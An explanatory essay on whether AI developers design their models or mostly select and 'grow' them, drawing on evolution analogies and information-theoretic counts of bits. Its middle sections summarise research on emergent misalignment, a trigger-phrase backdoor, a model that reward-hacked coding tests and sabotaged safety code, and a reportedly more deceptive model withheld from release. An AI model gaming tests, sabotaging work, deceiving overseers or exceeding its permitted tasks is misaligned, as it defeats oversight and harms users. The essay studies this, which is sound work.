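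The dispute matters for AI research because it shows that a high value of log₂(q/p) proves little by itself. Success may be more likely than under blind guessing because someone predicted what would work, because partial successes were easy to recognise, or because the problem was easier than it looked. Measuring foresight requires comparing single informed proposals with single blind ones on the same test.

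### Blind and informed changes to programs

Two experiments from 2020 and 2022 give some idea of the difference. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) measured how rarely blind variation produces a working learning algorithm. Its search built programs from 65 mathematical operations of the kind taught up to high school, and excluded machine-learning concepts such as gradients. Each program had one part to set up its memory, one to make predictions and one to learn from its errors.

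Even for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data, only about one random program in 10 million did as well as the standard method, which corresponds to 23 bits. This was after the researchers had limited the search to the necessary operations and fixed the length of each part of the program. For other simple tasks, good programs could be as rare as one in a trillion, or about 40 bits, the same as in the worked example above.

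An evolutionary search did much better than random sampling on the harder tasks. Real and Liang (2020) say it could be tens of thousands of times faster in *AutoML-Zero*, a shorter account for Google's research blog. That speedup is worth at least 13 bits. The search's mutations were random, but it gained this advantage by keeping partly successful programs and changing them further.

Starting from random programs, the evolutionary search rediscovered a small neural network and backpropagation, the standard way of calculating how to adjust each weight. In a later experiment on small pictures, the search started from empty programs and found several other techniques that researchers already used, such as averaging the weights during training. The best program classified 84.1% of test pictures correctly, compared with 82.2% for a simple neural network that the researchers had designed by hand.

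AutoML-Zero is a harder case for Byrnes than the search for a loss function, because people supplied much less of the answer, but it still fits the argument about slow trials. The search tested between 2,000 and 10,000 programs per second on each processor, so 10,000 processors would get through roughly 9 to 43 trillion programs in five days. A search on that scale was possible only because each test took a fraction of a millisecond. No one can test language models at anything like that rate. Real and Liang also acknowledged in 2020 that the search had "yet to evolve fundamentally new algorithms".

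In *Evolution through Large Models* (2022), Lehman, Jain and colleagues compared random and informed changes. They took a short program that checks whether the sum of four binary digits is odd or even and introduced up to five bugs. Four of the bugs were misnamed variables, and the fifth was a wrong number in the final calculation. They tested whether a single round of changes would repair it.

Random changes became exponentially less likely to succeed as the number of bugs increased. With five bugs, they produced no working program in 100,000 attempts, so the true success rate was probably below 3 in 100,000, which means a blind repair takes at least 15 bits of selection. A language model with 300 million weights, trained on programmers' code changes, could fix all five bugs at once. Adding more misnamed variables hardly affected its success rate, but adding an incorrect number lowered it.

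Random changes have to get each repair right separately, so the small probabilities multiply. The language model had learned that a misnamed variable usually needs the same correction everywhere it appears. Its input also included a description of what the program was supposed to do and the instruction "Fixed bugs", neither of which the random method could use. The model's advantage therefore came from information about the goal as well as from experience with code.

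This suggests that foresight is most useful when several parts have to change together. Worden's imaginary sense organ needed 40 bits and had to evolve in ten stages, each useful by itself. A designer who understands how the parts fit together can propose them all at once, even if none would help alone.

A language model can be good at proposing plausible changes to a design and still be poor at predicting which design will do best. In their main experiment, Lehman and colleagues used language models to propose changes to programs that build simulated walking robots, a task the original model had not seen in training. Starting from simple designs, the search produced hundreds of thousands of working robots. The team then trained a model on the results and tested how well it predicted the performance of an unfamiliar type of robot. The rank correlation between its predictions and the actual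 scores was only 0.08, where 1 would be perfect and 0 would mean no relationship.

*RLDISCOVER* (2026) describes a search of this kind, in which language models evolve reinforcement learning algorithms. The system's results exceeded those of its own version of SAC, an established human-designed algorithm, by a median of 39.8% across 17 tasks. The gains varied widely, with scores rising by 114% for a simulated running cheetah but by less than 1% for a four-legged walker. These gains combine the effects of informed proposals and selection, and separating the two would require running the same search with random changes.

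### Whether earlier trials paid for the foresight

In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell proposed that creative thought depends on blind variation and selective retention, meaning that people produce ideas without knowing which will work, then keep the good ones. If he is right, foresight is an earlier round of selection, and design doesn't escape the limit.

*The Principle of Blind Variation*, which builds on Campbell's work, applies the idea to practical problems. People don't usually try things at random, because they have expectations about what will work. But those expectations come from remembered successes and failures. The text suggests that all knowledge ultimately goes back to blind trials, though it presents this as a postulate.

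Some of these trials may happen in a researcher's head. Suppose the researcher in the worked example thought of 1,000 ideas, rejected 999 and tested the remaining one. If the ideas were generated blindly and the researcher always recognised the best, this mental selection would supply at most 10 of the 37 foresight bits. The other 27 would have to come from further rounds of thought or from what the researcher already knew.

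Even if Campbell's theory is correct about the origin of those 27 bits, the team's discarded training runs aren't a good measure of its contribution. The theory implies that many of the relevant discards happened elsewhere, in other people's experiments or in thoughts that nobody recorded, and a count of one team's discarded changes leaves those out.

Extending the count to the field's whole history would include more trials, but researchers learn more from a trial than whether to keep the change. A test score with 1,000 distinguishable values can supply up to 10 bits, while a decision to keep or drop the change uses at most one. The Yandex team, for example, used its small runs to predict good settings for much longer ones. Even if all foresight began with trials, the number of discarded changes doesn't limit how much the researchers learned.

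Reasoning can also replace trials. The AutoML-Zero search had to test huge numbers of programs to find backpropagation. A person who knows calculus can derive it on paper with the chain rule, without training a network. Mathematicians may have discovered calculus through trial and error of their own, as a follower of Campbell would say, but those trials involved no neural networks, and the same mathematics has been useful in thousands of other problems. Once someone has discovered a piece of knowledge, other people can use it without repeating the trials.

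The objection has more force against new ideas than against routine ones. Simonton (2013), in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, tried to settle the dispute over Campbell's theory by defining its terms more precisely. Simonton calls an idea "sighted" to the extent that it was likely to occur to the person, proved useful and was already known to be useful. Simonton argues that creativity is inversely related to sightedness.

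By this measure, reusing a proven architecture is a highly sighted idea but not a very creative one. The first team to try that architecture could not have been so sure it would work. Foresight may therefore account for most of the bits in the familiar parts of a model's design, while new parts depend more on selection. Foresight can still account for most of the bits in the whole design, because most projects reuse far more than they invent.

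### Evolution can learn what to vary

The contrast between blind evolution and informed design also depends on evolution being blind. Richard Watson, who studies evolution with computer models, thinks it is only partly blind. In *Intelligent design without a creator?* (2017), he argues that past selection affects which variations arise later, which he also argued with the biologist Eörs Szathmáry in 2016.

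For example, a mutation can change the length of an animal's forelimbs or hindlimbs, but it can also change whether the two tend to vary together. Making the animal taller takes one mutation if they vary together but at least two if they vary separately, and an animal with only one of them may be worse off than before. Selection that favours animals with matching limbs can therefore make later changes in height much easier.

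Suppose, for illustration, that a suitable change in each pair of limbs has a probability of 1 in 1,000 per birth. Both changes will then occur together by chance only once in a million births. If a single mutation that lengthens all four limbs also occurs once in 1,000 births, linking the limbs makes the useful variation 1,000 times more likely, which is equivalent to about 10 bits.

Watson's computer models suggest that this can happen throughout the network of genes that control each other. Selection strengthens or weakens the links between genes much as training changes the connections in a neural network. The resulting network can help with new problems as well as old ones, even though the process involves no foresight.

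Those 10 bits have the same form as foresight bits, log₂(q/p), although no one predicted anything. The formula measures how much better a proposal is than a blind one, whether the improvement comes from prediction or from a useful bias left by past selection. This weakens any argument that treats all biological variation as blind. It also means that comparing researchers with a wholly blind process can exaggerate how much they differ from evolution.

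In practice, researchers can still adapt much faster than evolution, which has to build its biases into genes through selection over many generations. A researcher can change what to try next after reading one paper or looking at one failed run, and can share the lesson with people on other projects the same day. Researchers can also aim at a goal that no earlier design was selected for, if they understand the problem well enough to predict what will help. Their hit rate measures how often they understand it that well.

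AI development can still be evolutionary in a broader sense when its variation is informed. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats whole trained models as the organisms. New models inherit weights, architecture or training recipes from older ones, and developers copy some models and abandon others. Changes to the data or architecture take the place of mutations. Evolution in this sense requires inheritance, variation and differences in success, but the variation doesn't have to be blind. The foresight view therefore doesn't need Byrnes's stronger claim that engineers have replaced evolution, only that engineers' proposals are much more likely to work than blind ones.

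## The case that researchers set up training but do not design its product

Byrnes credits engineers with designing the learning algorithm. People who hold the third view mostly agree, but they point out that people talk to the trained model rather than the algorithm, and gradient descent set that model's weights.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave this view its best-known slogan, "Grown, Not Crafted", as the title of the second chapter of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the book's online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 2*, they write that modern AIs are code running on computers but break many of the assumptions people make about human inventions.

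Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) explains that researchers have no idea how to choose good weights for a language model in advance, so training starts from random ones. Soares told the political scientist Yascha Mounk in an interview that people understand the process that adjusts the weights, but nobody quite knows why the resulting machine can hold a conversation. If it threatens a reporter, he said, its developers can't work out exactly why.

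On this view, foresight about training is different from foresight about the model. The Yandex team's formula, for example, predicts which settings will give the lowest error. Many different sets of weights could reach the same error, and the formula does not predict how the model will do arithmetic or respond to an insult.

### What engineers know about the inside of a model

In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, another part of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares compare language models with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue's engineers could explain every number in the program and predict with some confidence what changing it would do. They wouldn't have included a part without knowing what it did. Yudkowsky and Soares say that researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, have not reached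 even a thousandth of that understanding, though they admit they didn't calculate the figure.

People who make this case accept that engineers know a lot about language models. An engineer can read every weight and follow every multiplication. But explaining a model this way is like using quantum physics to explain a car's differential, the mechanism that lets two wheels on one axle turn at different speeds. The physics is correct, but someone who wants to know how a differential works needs to hear about the gears. Nobody can yet fully explain a language model at the equivalent level.

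One example shows how much work it takes to find a single mechanism inside a model. In 2024, people noticed that language models often ranked 9.11 above 9.9. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, had recorded which kinds of text most strongly activated each neuron in a small model, Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, and had trained another AI to summarise the results in English. When they asked the model to compare the two numbers, some of the most active neurons were associated with the September 11 attacks, dates or Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those activations, the model gave the right answer.

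Probably no one at Meta, which made the model, decided that it should read decimals as dates. It presumably learned to do this from the training text. Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration but added that the same mistake would have been trivial to fix in a five-line program.

Developers of the leading models also make this case. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei quotes a favorite saying of Chris Olah, a fellow founder of Anthropic, that these systems are "grown more than they are built". An AI developer chooses the conditions of training, much as a gardener chooses the species, water, sunlight and trellis. In both cases the detailed structure emerges from those conditions and is hard to explain even afterwards.

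The comparison with a plant also shows that something grown can still be controlled. A gardener can't predict where each leaf will be, but someone who plants tomato seeds gets tomatoes. Amodei mentions economies and snowflakes as other systems that people understand, and sometimes control, in principle but not in detail. It matters less that nobody designed a model's mechanisms if the behaviour people care about is more like the kind of fruit, which the gardener can choose, than the position of a leaf, which the gardener can't predict.

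Interpretability might eventually give engineers more control over the details. Anthropic's researchers found over 30 million features, combinations of neurons that represent recognisable concepts, in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts, so 30 million would be about 3% of them. When the researchers amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations. They changed the model's behaviour deliberately and without retraining it, although they first had to find a feature that training had produced.

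Goodfire's *Intentional Design* proposes using such tools during training to shape what a model learns from each piece of data. That would make the product of training much more like a design, but the essay describes a plan rather than a result.

### Structure that nobody chose

In a LessWrong discussion about comparing AI with evolution, one commenter argued that the structure of a trained model is mostly discovered rather than engineered, and that it can include complicated algorithms nobody knows are there. Another replied that the architecture restricts what training can discover. GPT-3, for example, has 96 layers, so the calculation that chooses each token has to fit into 96 stages. Evolution has no such restriction, so it can favour a mutation whose effects take ten million steps in sequence, as long as the animal has enough energy. Engineers therefore rule out a vast number of possible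 mechanisms, even though they don't know which of the remaining ones training will find.

Byrnes met a similar objection in the comments on *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. Commenters challenged the claim that people invented every well-known learning algorithm by citing GPT-3, which can often do a new task after reading a few examples, without any change to its weights. Byrnes answered that this kind of learning wouldn't be enough for AGI by itself. That may be true, but GPT-3's training still produced a way of learning that nobody programmed.

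Another commenter argued that machine learning differs from the older engineering in Byrnes's examples, such as building flying machines, because it already depends on an enormous automated search. The commenter said that trained models had improved massively while the human-written algorithms that train them had changed very little. Byrnes objected that some of those changes were important, including the invention of the transformer. They may both be right, since one design can underlie years of improvement that came largely from more data and computing. The transformer dates from 2017, and the Olmo team was still using one in 2025.

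The disagreement is also about whether people or training will determine the large-scale layout of future systems. One critic expected training to assign vision to the first few layers of a network, for instance, and language to another region, much as evolution laid out the regions of the brain. People might build in a few big modules, but the critic thought that "the trend has been pushing the other way" and that training would determine far more of the structure.

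Byrnes replied with a rough estimate in bits. The human neocortex, the outer part of the brain, may have around 180 regions. Specifying how to connect them and how each should learn might take hundreds or a few thousand bits, but not millions. Engineers could supply that information by copying from neuroanatomy or making sensible guesses, and use automated search for some of the settings.

This estimate is for a system that hasn't learned anything yet. Byrnes doesn't claim that anyone designs what the system then learns. A trained image classifier can correctly identify a tench, a kind of fish, by multiplying a picture's pixels by some giant matrices, and Byrnes finds the procedure as baffling as everyone else does.

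Engineers deliberately leave most of a model's content to training instead of designing it. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in "The Bitter Lesson" (2019) that general methods using more computing have outperformed methods based on human knowledge of a problem. Byrnes takes this as advice to write an algorithm that can learn facts such as "tires are black" instead of writing those facts into a program.

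### The designer who pressed go

Byrnes has also used a thought experiment to show how little control good design can give. In it, humans did not evolve. A designer called Ev created them 100,000 years ago on the African savannah and wanted them to have as many descendants as possible.

Ev starts by giving humans a powerful learning algorithm so that they can understand the world. She then adds innate drives, each for a good reason. She doesn't want humans to injure themselves, so she makes injuries painful. She wants them to eat sugary food, so she puts a sweetness detector on the tongue and makes sweet things rewarding, especially when they are hungry. She tests her humans on the savannah, fixes some problems, and then leaves them alone.

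When she comes back, people are eating ice cream and drinking cola. She meant the urge to explore for the local landscape, but some people satisfy it indoors by playing video games. Some care a lot about tattoos or about where Jupiter is in the sky. Others dislike the drives she gave them and take Ozempic to change their hunger or Adderall to change their attention. Ev would have found most of this very hard to predict, even though she had designed the drives and the learning algorithm in full detail.

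Ev works almost entirely by foresight, so she contributes many foresight bits. But she earned those bits with a design that worked on the savannah, and they don't cover what a learning creature will come to want after it has changed its surroundings. Replacing natural selection with an intelligent designer therefore doesn't remove the surprises, because many of them come from what the creature learns after the designer has finished.

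The example is weaker evidence of how large the surprises would be. Byrnes takes the outcome from actual history, which had no designer, and assumes that Ev would have chosen much the same drives as evolution did. A designer that capable might have guessed that people would find ways to concentrate sugar. Ev also stays away for 100,000 years, while the developers of today's models can examine and retrain them. Byrnes has in mind future AI systems that act on their own and invent new technology without detailed human approval.

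### Correcting a model during training

Quintin Pope thinks developers' ability to step in during training is the main reason not to expect AI to turn out as people did. Evolution acts on the genome and has almost no direct influence on what an animal learns. People like ice cream because they eat it and find it rewarding. There was no ice cream in the environment where humans evolved, so evolution could not select against a taste for it. AI developers, by contrast, train the learned behaviour itself. They can penalise unwanted behaviour, or at least avoid rewarding it.

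Pope also objects to treating ancient and modern people as the same system in two environments. Each generation learns from scratch, so ancient and modern people are separately trained systems. A released AI model, by contrast, is one trained system that receives new inputs. Pope expects two systems trained on different data to differ more than one system does when its inputs change, which would make human history a misleadingly gloomy guide to AI.

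A critic complained that on this account everything depends on the details of how people train a system. Pope asked where else the system's behaviour could come from. Programmers choose the data and the conditions of training, and those determine how the model behaves. The third view describes the same process but emphasises that programmers directly control only those choices. If everything in the model results from them, researchers can still have a lot of influence over it, but they need to know which choices produce which behaviour.

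Researchers also need to notice bad behaviour before they can penalise it. Amodei points out that this is hardest for deception, because a deceptive model may behave well whenever someone is testing it. Anthropic had one team deliberately train a flaw into a model and asked other teams to work out what was wrong. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools, but they knew there was a flaw to find.

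### A narrow change with broad effects

Experiments that change one part of training can show how closely the result follows the plan. In the best-known case of an unintended effect, Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues (*Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw.

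The researchers then asked the model eight open-ended questions that had nothing to do with code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They classed about 20% of its answers as misaligned, compared with none of the original GPT-4o's. The model said that AIs should enslave humans, praised Nazis, and gave dangerous advice to a bored user. On a wider set of questions that the team had chosen in advance, about 6% of its answers were misaligned.

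A copy of GPT-4o trained on secure code showed no such change. Another copy was trained on examples in which the user asked for the flawed code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security, and it also gave hardly any misaligned answers. The flaws alone were therefore not enough to cause the broad change, which seems to depend on what the examples imply about an assistant that would insert flaws without being asked.

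The effect can also stay hidden. The team trained a version in which the assistant wrote flawed code only when the request contained a trigger phrase. The model gave misaligned answers less than 0.1% of the time without the phrase, but more often than in the first experiment with it. A developer who didn't know the phrase would have seen almost no misaligned answers to penalise.

Before publishing, the team showed other AI safety researchers a list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results as very surprising.

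The effect also occurs in other models and with training data other than code. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to take up dangerous sports. Up to 40% of the answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion weights. In one experiment, the researchers froze the original weights and trained only a single small add-on to the network, which was enough to cause the effect.

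Emergent misalignment also takes little training to reverse. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI's Miles Wang and colleagues (2025) found features inside the affected models that correspond to unpleasant characters. One of these, a "toxic persona", had the strongest influence. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored good behaviour. This supports Pope, at least for a problem that researchers have already noticed.

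An experiment at Anthropic was closer to how companies train their models. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, such as making a program stop early so that the test wrongly records a pass. They then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training, choosing ones where such cheating worked. The objective rewarded passing the tests, although developers want a working program.

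The model learned to cheat, as the researchers had expected. As it did so, its behaviour also got worse in tests unrelated to cheating on code. When the researchers asked it to work on a program for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the program 12% of the time. They then applied a standard form of corrective training, which penalised bad behaviour in conversations. The model behaved well in conversations afterwards, but the improvement did not fully carry over to longer tasks it worked on as an agent, where it still misbehaved.

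The researchers got much better results from a different correction, which was to add a line to the model's training instructions presenting cheating as acceptable in that setting. The model still cheated in more than 99% of attempts, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%. Similarly, in Betley's experiment, explaining that the flawed code was for a computer security class prevented the broad change. By the time they tried the added line, researchers had some idea of what produced the effect.

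### Changes that worked as planned

Leaving material out of the training data has had more predictable results. In *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some of them on data filtered to remove documents that could help someone make a biological weapon. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. The models trained on filtered data knew little about the subject and did as well as the others on unrelated tests.

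The team then tried to put the knowledge back by training the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The models resisted this far better than models whose developers had added safeguards after the main training. But a filtered model could still use dangerous information in its prompt, for instance from a search tool. Filtering would therefore meet a developer's goal of making a model that lacks certain facts, but only partly meet the goal of making one that cannot help with a weapon.

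Moonshot tried something similar on a much more capable model, to reduce its ability to carry out cyberattacks. The Next Web reported in October 2026, in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, that the company had removed cyberattack material from the model's training. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over it.

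The change worked in the intended direction, but the model remained much better at hacking than its predecessor. This may be because hacking depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot did not want to remove. Knowledge of dangerous biology may be easier to separate from the rest of what a model learns.

Filtering affects what a model knows or can do, but Cameron Tice, Puria Radmard and colleagues tried to influence its character in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They suspected that models learn how an AI behaves partly from what people write about AI, much of which describes machines turning against their makers. To test this, they trained models with 6.9 billion weights on data with different amounts of such writing.

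Adding artificial documents about AIs that behave well reduced the models' misalignment score from 45% to 9%, while adding documents about AIs that behave badly raised it. The later training that turns a model into an assistant weakened these differences without removing them. The researchers had predicted the direction of each effect, and the two were opposite, which makes a coincidence unlikely. However, the models were small by current standards, and a good score on such tests doesn't guarantee good behaviour over weeks of independent work.

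Nobody in this experiment chose any weights or knew which mechanisms would make a model behave better. The researchers still changed the model's character in the way they intended. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that developers don't know how their models work inside, but this result shows that developers can sometimes bring about a broad trait without that knowledge.

### Discarding a finished model

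OpenAI had planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved the release in late September. According to a Reuters story, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it had permission to do.

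OpenAI presumably tried to make the model honest and obedient, and it had far more experience with earlier models than the teams in the experiments above. Its foresight was not enough, so it also relied on selection. A decision to keep or discard one finished model supplies at most one bit, and that bit must cost vastly more than each bit the Olmo team gained by comparing learning rates.

OpenAI learned more than that one bit from the tests, because they revealed particular faults that it could try to correct in the next model. Although OpenAI did not design the deception, it decided in advance what to test for and refused to release a model that failed. The phrase "grown, not crafted" can obscure this kind of influence. The company released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

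### How often the effect matches the intention

These cases can't give a reliable success rate. Betley's team could publish because its result was surprising, and O'Brien's team could publish because its method worked. Companies rarely announce that a routine change did what they expected, and they have reasons to keep quiet about changes that went wrong.

Even so, each experiment produced the change the researchers aimed for. GPT-4o learned to write insecure code, Anthropic's model learned to pass the tests, and the filtered models lacked the knowledge that the filter removed. The effect in Moonshot's case was modest. The unwelcome surprises were in behaviour that the training examples didn't cover. A decision can therefore have its intended effect on the measure a researcher had in mind and also change a great deal elsewhere. Betley's 6,000 examples changed much of the model's behaviour,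 but no one controlled most of that change.

Rare surprises of this kind can still spoil a model that depends on many decisions. Suppose that 99 out of 100 changes to training have no serious side effects, and that a company makes 100 such changes between one model and the next. If the side effects are independent, the chance that at least one change has a serious one is 63%. A team could therefore be right about nearly every decision and still end up with a model it can't release.

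## What a count of bits measures, and what it leaves out

In a hypothetical example, a lab trains two models, each with 10 billion weights. Both learn from the same text, except that for one model a filter drops every page with more than two swear words. The lab checks how often each model gives replies that are both helpful and polite, and keeps the one trained on the filtered text.

There are at least five ways to count how much the lab influenced the model by choosing the filter. The answers range from about half a bit to 160 billion bits.

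### Five counts of one decision

If we count discards, the answer is one bit. The lab kept one of two models, so selection gained at most log₂ 2 bits.

We could instead count the length of the decision's description, the fewest bits someone else would need to carry it out. A colleague who has both versions on disk needs only 1 bit, for "filtered" or "unfiltered". Someone who has only the unfiltered pages needs the rule itself. "Drop every page with more than two swear words" has 46 characters, and compressed English takes roughly 1 bit per character, so the rule takes about 46 bits. Someone who also needed a list of swear words would need more.

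Leverage is how much of a model one decision changes, whether or not anyone intended the change. One way to measure it is to count the weights that differ between the models trained with and without the filter. Both training runs start from the same random weights and stay identical until the first page that the filter removed. After that, each adjustment starts from slightly different weights in the two runs, so the difference spreads. By the end, nearly all 10 billion weights differ, which at 16 bits each is about 160 billion bits.

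Optimization power measures how good a result is compared with a baseline, the distribution of results one would expect without the influence in question. Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) defines it as

−log₂(share of baseline results that are at least as good)

In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), someone achieves the second-best of eight equally likely outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the share is a quarter and the optimization power is 2 bits. Now suppose the lab also trained 1,000 models on the unfiltered text from different random starting weights, and only one did as well as the filtered model. The share is then 1 in 1,000, which gives about 10 bits.

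Steering is how many distinguishable results a researcher can bring about at will, counted in bits. Philosophers of biology have a similar idea, which is how "specific" a cause is to its effect. Woodward (2009) discusses it in *Causation in Biology*, and Bourrat (2021), in *Measuring Causal Invariance Formally*, explains one sense of it with Woodward's example of a radio. The on/off switch changes everything that comes out of the speaker but can bring about only two results, sound or silence. The dial can bring about many, because each position can select a different station.

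Griffiths and colleagues, in *Measuring Causal Specificity* (2015), proposed a way to measure this with information theory. Applied to the lab, their measure is

H(result) − H(result given the choice)

H is entropy, the amount of uncertainty in bits. The formula gives how much uncertainty about the result disappears once someone sets the choice. In one of Bourrat's examples, six settings lead to three results, two settings to each. The formula then gives log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, although choosing among six settings takes 2.58 bits.

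If the two training sets always produce distinguishable behaviour, the lab's choice between them gives it 1 bit of steering. If chance differences between training runs mean that a tester who sees only the behaviour identifies the training set correctly 90% of the time, the figure falls to 0.53 bits.

| What one counts | How to calculate it | Answer for the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Variants discarded | log₂ N for one kept out of N | 1 discard, at most 1 bit |
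| Description length | Length of the shortest sufficient instruction | 1 bit, or about 46 with the rule spelled out |
| Leverage | Number of weights that differ | Nearly 10 billion weights, or 160 billion bits |
| Optimization power | −log₂(share of baseline at least as good) | About 10 bits against unfiltered models |
| Steering | H(result) − H(result given the choice) | 1 bit, or 0.53 if results overlap |

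Griffiths and colleagues point out that their measure isn't well defined until each setting of the cause is given a probability. If the lab filters its text in 99 projects out of 100, learning which option it took in any one project gives only about 0.08 bits on average. That figure reflects the lab's habits, so to measure what the lab could do, it makes more sense to give both options equal odds, as the table does.

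### How the baseline changes the answer

Optimization power is the hardest of the five to determine because it depends heavily on the baseline. If the baseline is a coin toss between the lab's two finished models, half the possible results are at least as good as the filtered model, so the choice counts as 1 bit instead of 10.

If the baseline were random weights, the figure would be enormous, because almost every random setting of 10 billion weights produces gibberish. (It couldn't exceed 160 billion bits, because the filtered model is one of the possible settings.) But the unfiltered model would score nearly as many bits, so hardly any of them would measure the filter's effect.

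If the baseline is instead models from competent labs that all use similar filters, this lab's choice could score close to zero. *Measuring Optimization Power* describes the same tendency in everyday judgement, where people give little credit for solutions that seem obvious to them, even ones that a chimpanzee would find very hard. By that standard, the decision to train a language model on text at all gets no credit, because every lab makes it.

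The baseline also affects who gets credit for a result. Yudkowsky's example is Deep Blue, whose programmers did their work once, whereas the program had to search for good moves in every game. Its victories count towards the programmers' optimization power if the baseline is a world without the program, and towards the program's own if the baseline is the same computer playing random moves.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objected that the formula leaves out the number of trials. A lab that thinks of the filter on its first attempt and a lab that finds it after 500 failures get the same score if their models are equally good. Optimization power therefore counts foresight and selection together, much as Dembski and Marks's active information does.

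A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* raised a different objection. Pressing a button that brings about the best possible world scores vastly more bits than pressing one that delivers a taco, even if the two buttons are equally easy to press. The score also depends on the surroundings, since a taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in the desert. The commenter concluded that working out the right baseline is practically "the entire problem" of measuring how hard something is.

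Optimization power is still useful because, unlike the other counts, it depends on whether the result was good. But a figure means very little without a baseline. Two people who agree about everything that happened in the lab can differ by billions of bits about the same filter if they use different baselines.

### Why a two-way choice carries at most one bit

Leverage and steering can differ so much, with one choice changing 160 billion bits but carrying only one, because the weights can't vary independently. Once the lab has fixed the code, the text and the random starting weights, training can end in only two ways. Someone who has both finished files needs the answer to only one yes-or-no question to know which one the lab released, and therefore all 160 billion of its bits.

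In general, the information that a decision gives about a result can't exceed the information in the decision:

I(decision; weights) ≤ H(decision) ≤ log₂(number of options)

I(decision; weights) is the mutual information between the decision and the weights, or how much learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. It is the same quantity as steering, with the exact weights as the result. Behaviour depends on the weights, so the decision can't provide more information about a model's behaviour than about its weights. Giving both models the same further training may blur the difference between them, but it can't add information about which training set the lab chose.

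The same limit applies to long series of decisions. Suppose someone plays an online game that accepts 10,000 yes-or-no inputs per second, and wants to make every character fall over at once. An hour of play contains 36 million inputs. If some sequence of those inputs is certain to make this happen, random inputs would make it happen with a probability of at least 1 in 2³⁶ ⁰⁰⁰ ⁰⁰⁰. The player can't reliably cause anything that is less likely than that under random inputs.

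This argument takes random key presses as its baseline. One reader pointed out that a more natural baseline might be a player who presses nothing. A single key press could then produce a result that would otherwise never happen, and the number of bits would have no limit. Likewise, the filter scored 10 bits of optimization power because the baseline contained only unfiltered models, with no chance of the lab choosing the filter. The choice is worth at most 1 bit when the baseline is a coin toss between the two finished models.

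Choosing between the two training sets can pass on at most one bit, whether the chooser is an expert who knows that the filter will work or a novice who guesses. A random pick finds the better set half the time, so perfect foresight can at most double the chance of success, which is one foresight bit.

But foresight changes what the limit depends on. Selection can gain no more bits than the number of variants it discards, whereas a designer can write down a long series of good decisions without discarding anything. Suppose a team writes 10,000 lines of training code, each 40 characters long. Even compressed to 1 bit per character, the code would contain 400,000 bits, while a year of 1,000 comparisons would yield at most 1,000. For a lab that relies on design, the limit is the total length of its decisions, including the code, the settings and the rules for choosing data.

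That length is only an upper limit on steering. A programmer can add a thousand lines that never run, and the model's weights will be the same. Labs also copy much of their code from other people, so the length of a lab's code is a poor measure of how much the lab itself decided.

### How short a design can be

Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, measured the length of a design without counting what experts already knew. They were working on a problem with ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures that researchers had used for years to train and test image classifiers. Because researchers kept changing their designs and testing them again on the same pictures, the designs might have come to suit those pictures rather than pictures in general.

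A short description limits how well a design can fit the test pictures by luck, because there are only 2ᵏ possible descriptions of k bits, and each gives one chance of a lucky fit. The limit on selection follows from the same reasoning. If a design takes k bits to describe and the test set contains N pictures, then with high probability the error due to luck is at most a small constant times √(k/N).

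The length of a description depends on what the reader already knows. Arora and Zhang imagine a referee who, like Rip van Winkle, has been asleep since ImageNet's test set was created. The referee knows everything that was known then and nothing discovered since. The description has to let this referee build a network that performs as well as the original.

For example, the referee understands "train with momentum 0.9", because momentum was a familiar technique before 2012. Researchers invented batch normalization later and may have adopted it partly because it did well on ImageNet. The referee wouldn't understand "use batch normalization", so the description has to include the formula, which takes about 100 bits.

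Arora and Zhang described two well-known networks in this way. They counted English at either 1 bit per character or 10 bits per word. The second figure assumes a vocabulary of 875 words, the number of approved general words in a simplified English for aircraft maintenance manuals. They argued that training a neural network is probably no more complicated than flying an airliner.

They also made the calculation both with and without assuming that the referee knows about AlexNet, the network whose success in 2012 started the deep learning boom. AlexNet's designers may have finished it without using the 2012 test set, and if so, the referee can know about it.

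| Network | If the referee knows AlexNet | If not |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 426–556 bits | 729–1,032 bits |
| DenseNet-264 | 362–454 bits | 741–980 bits |

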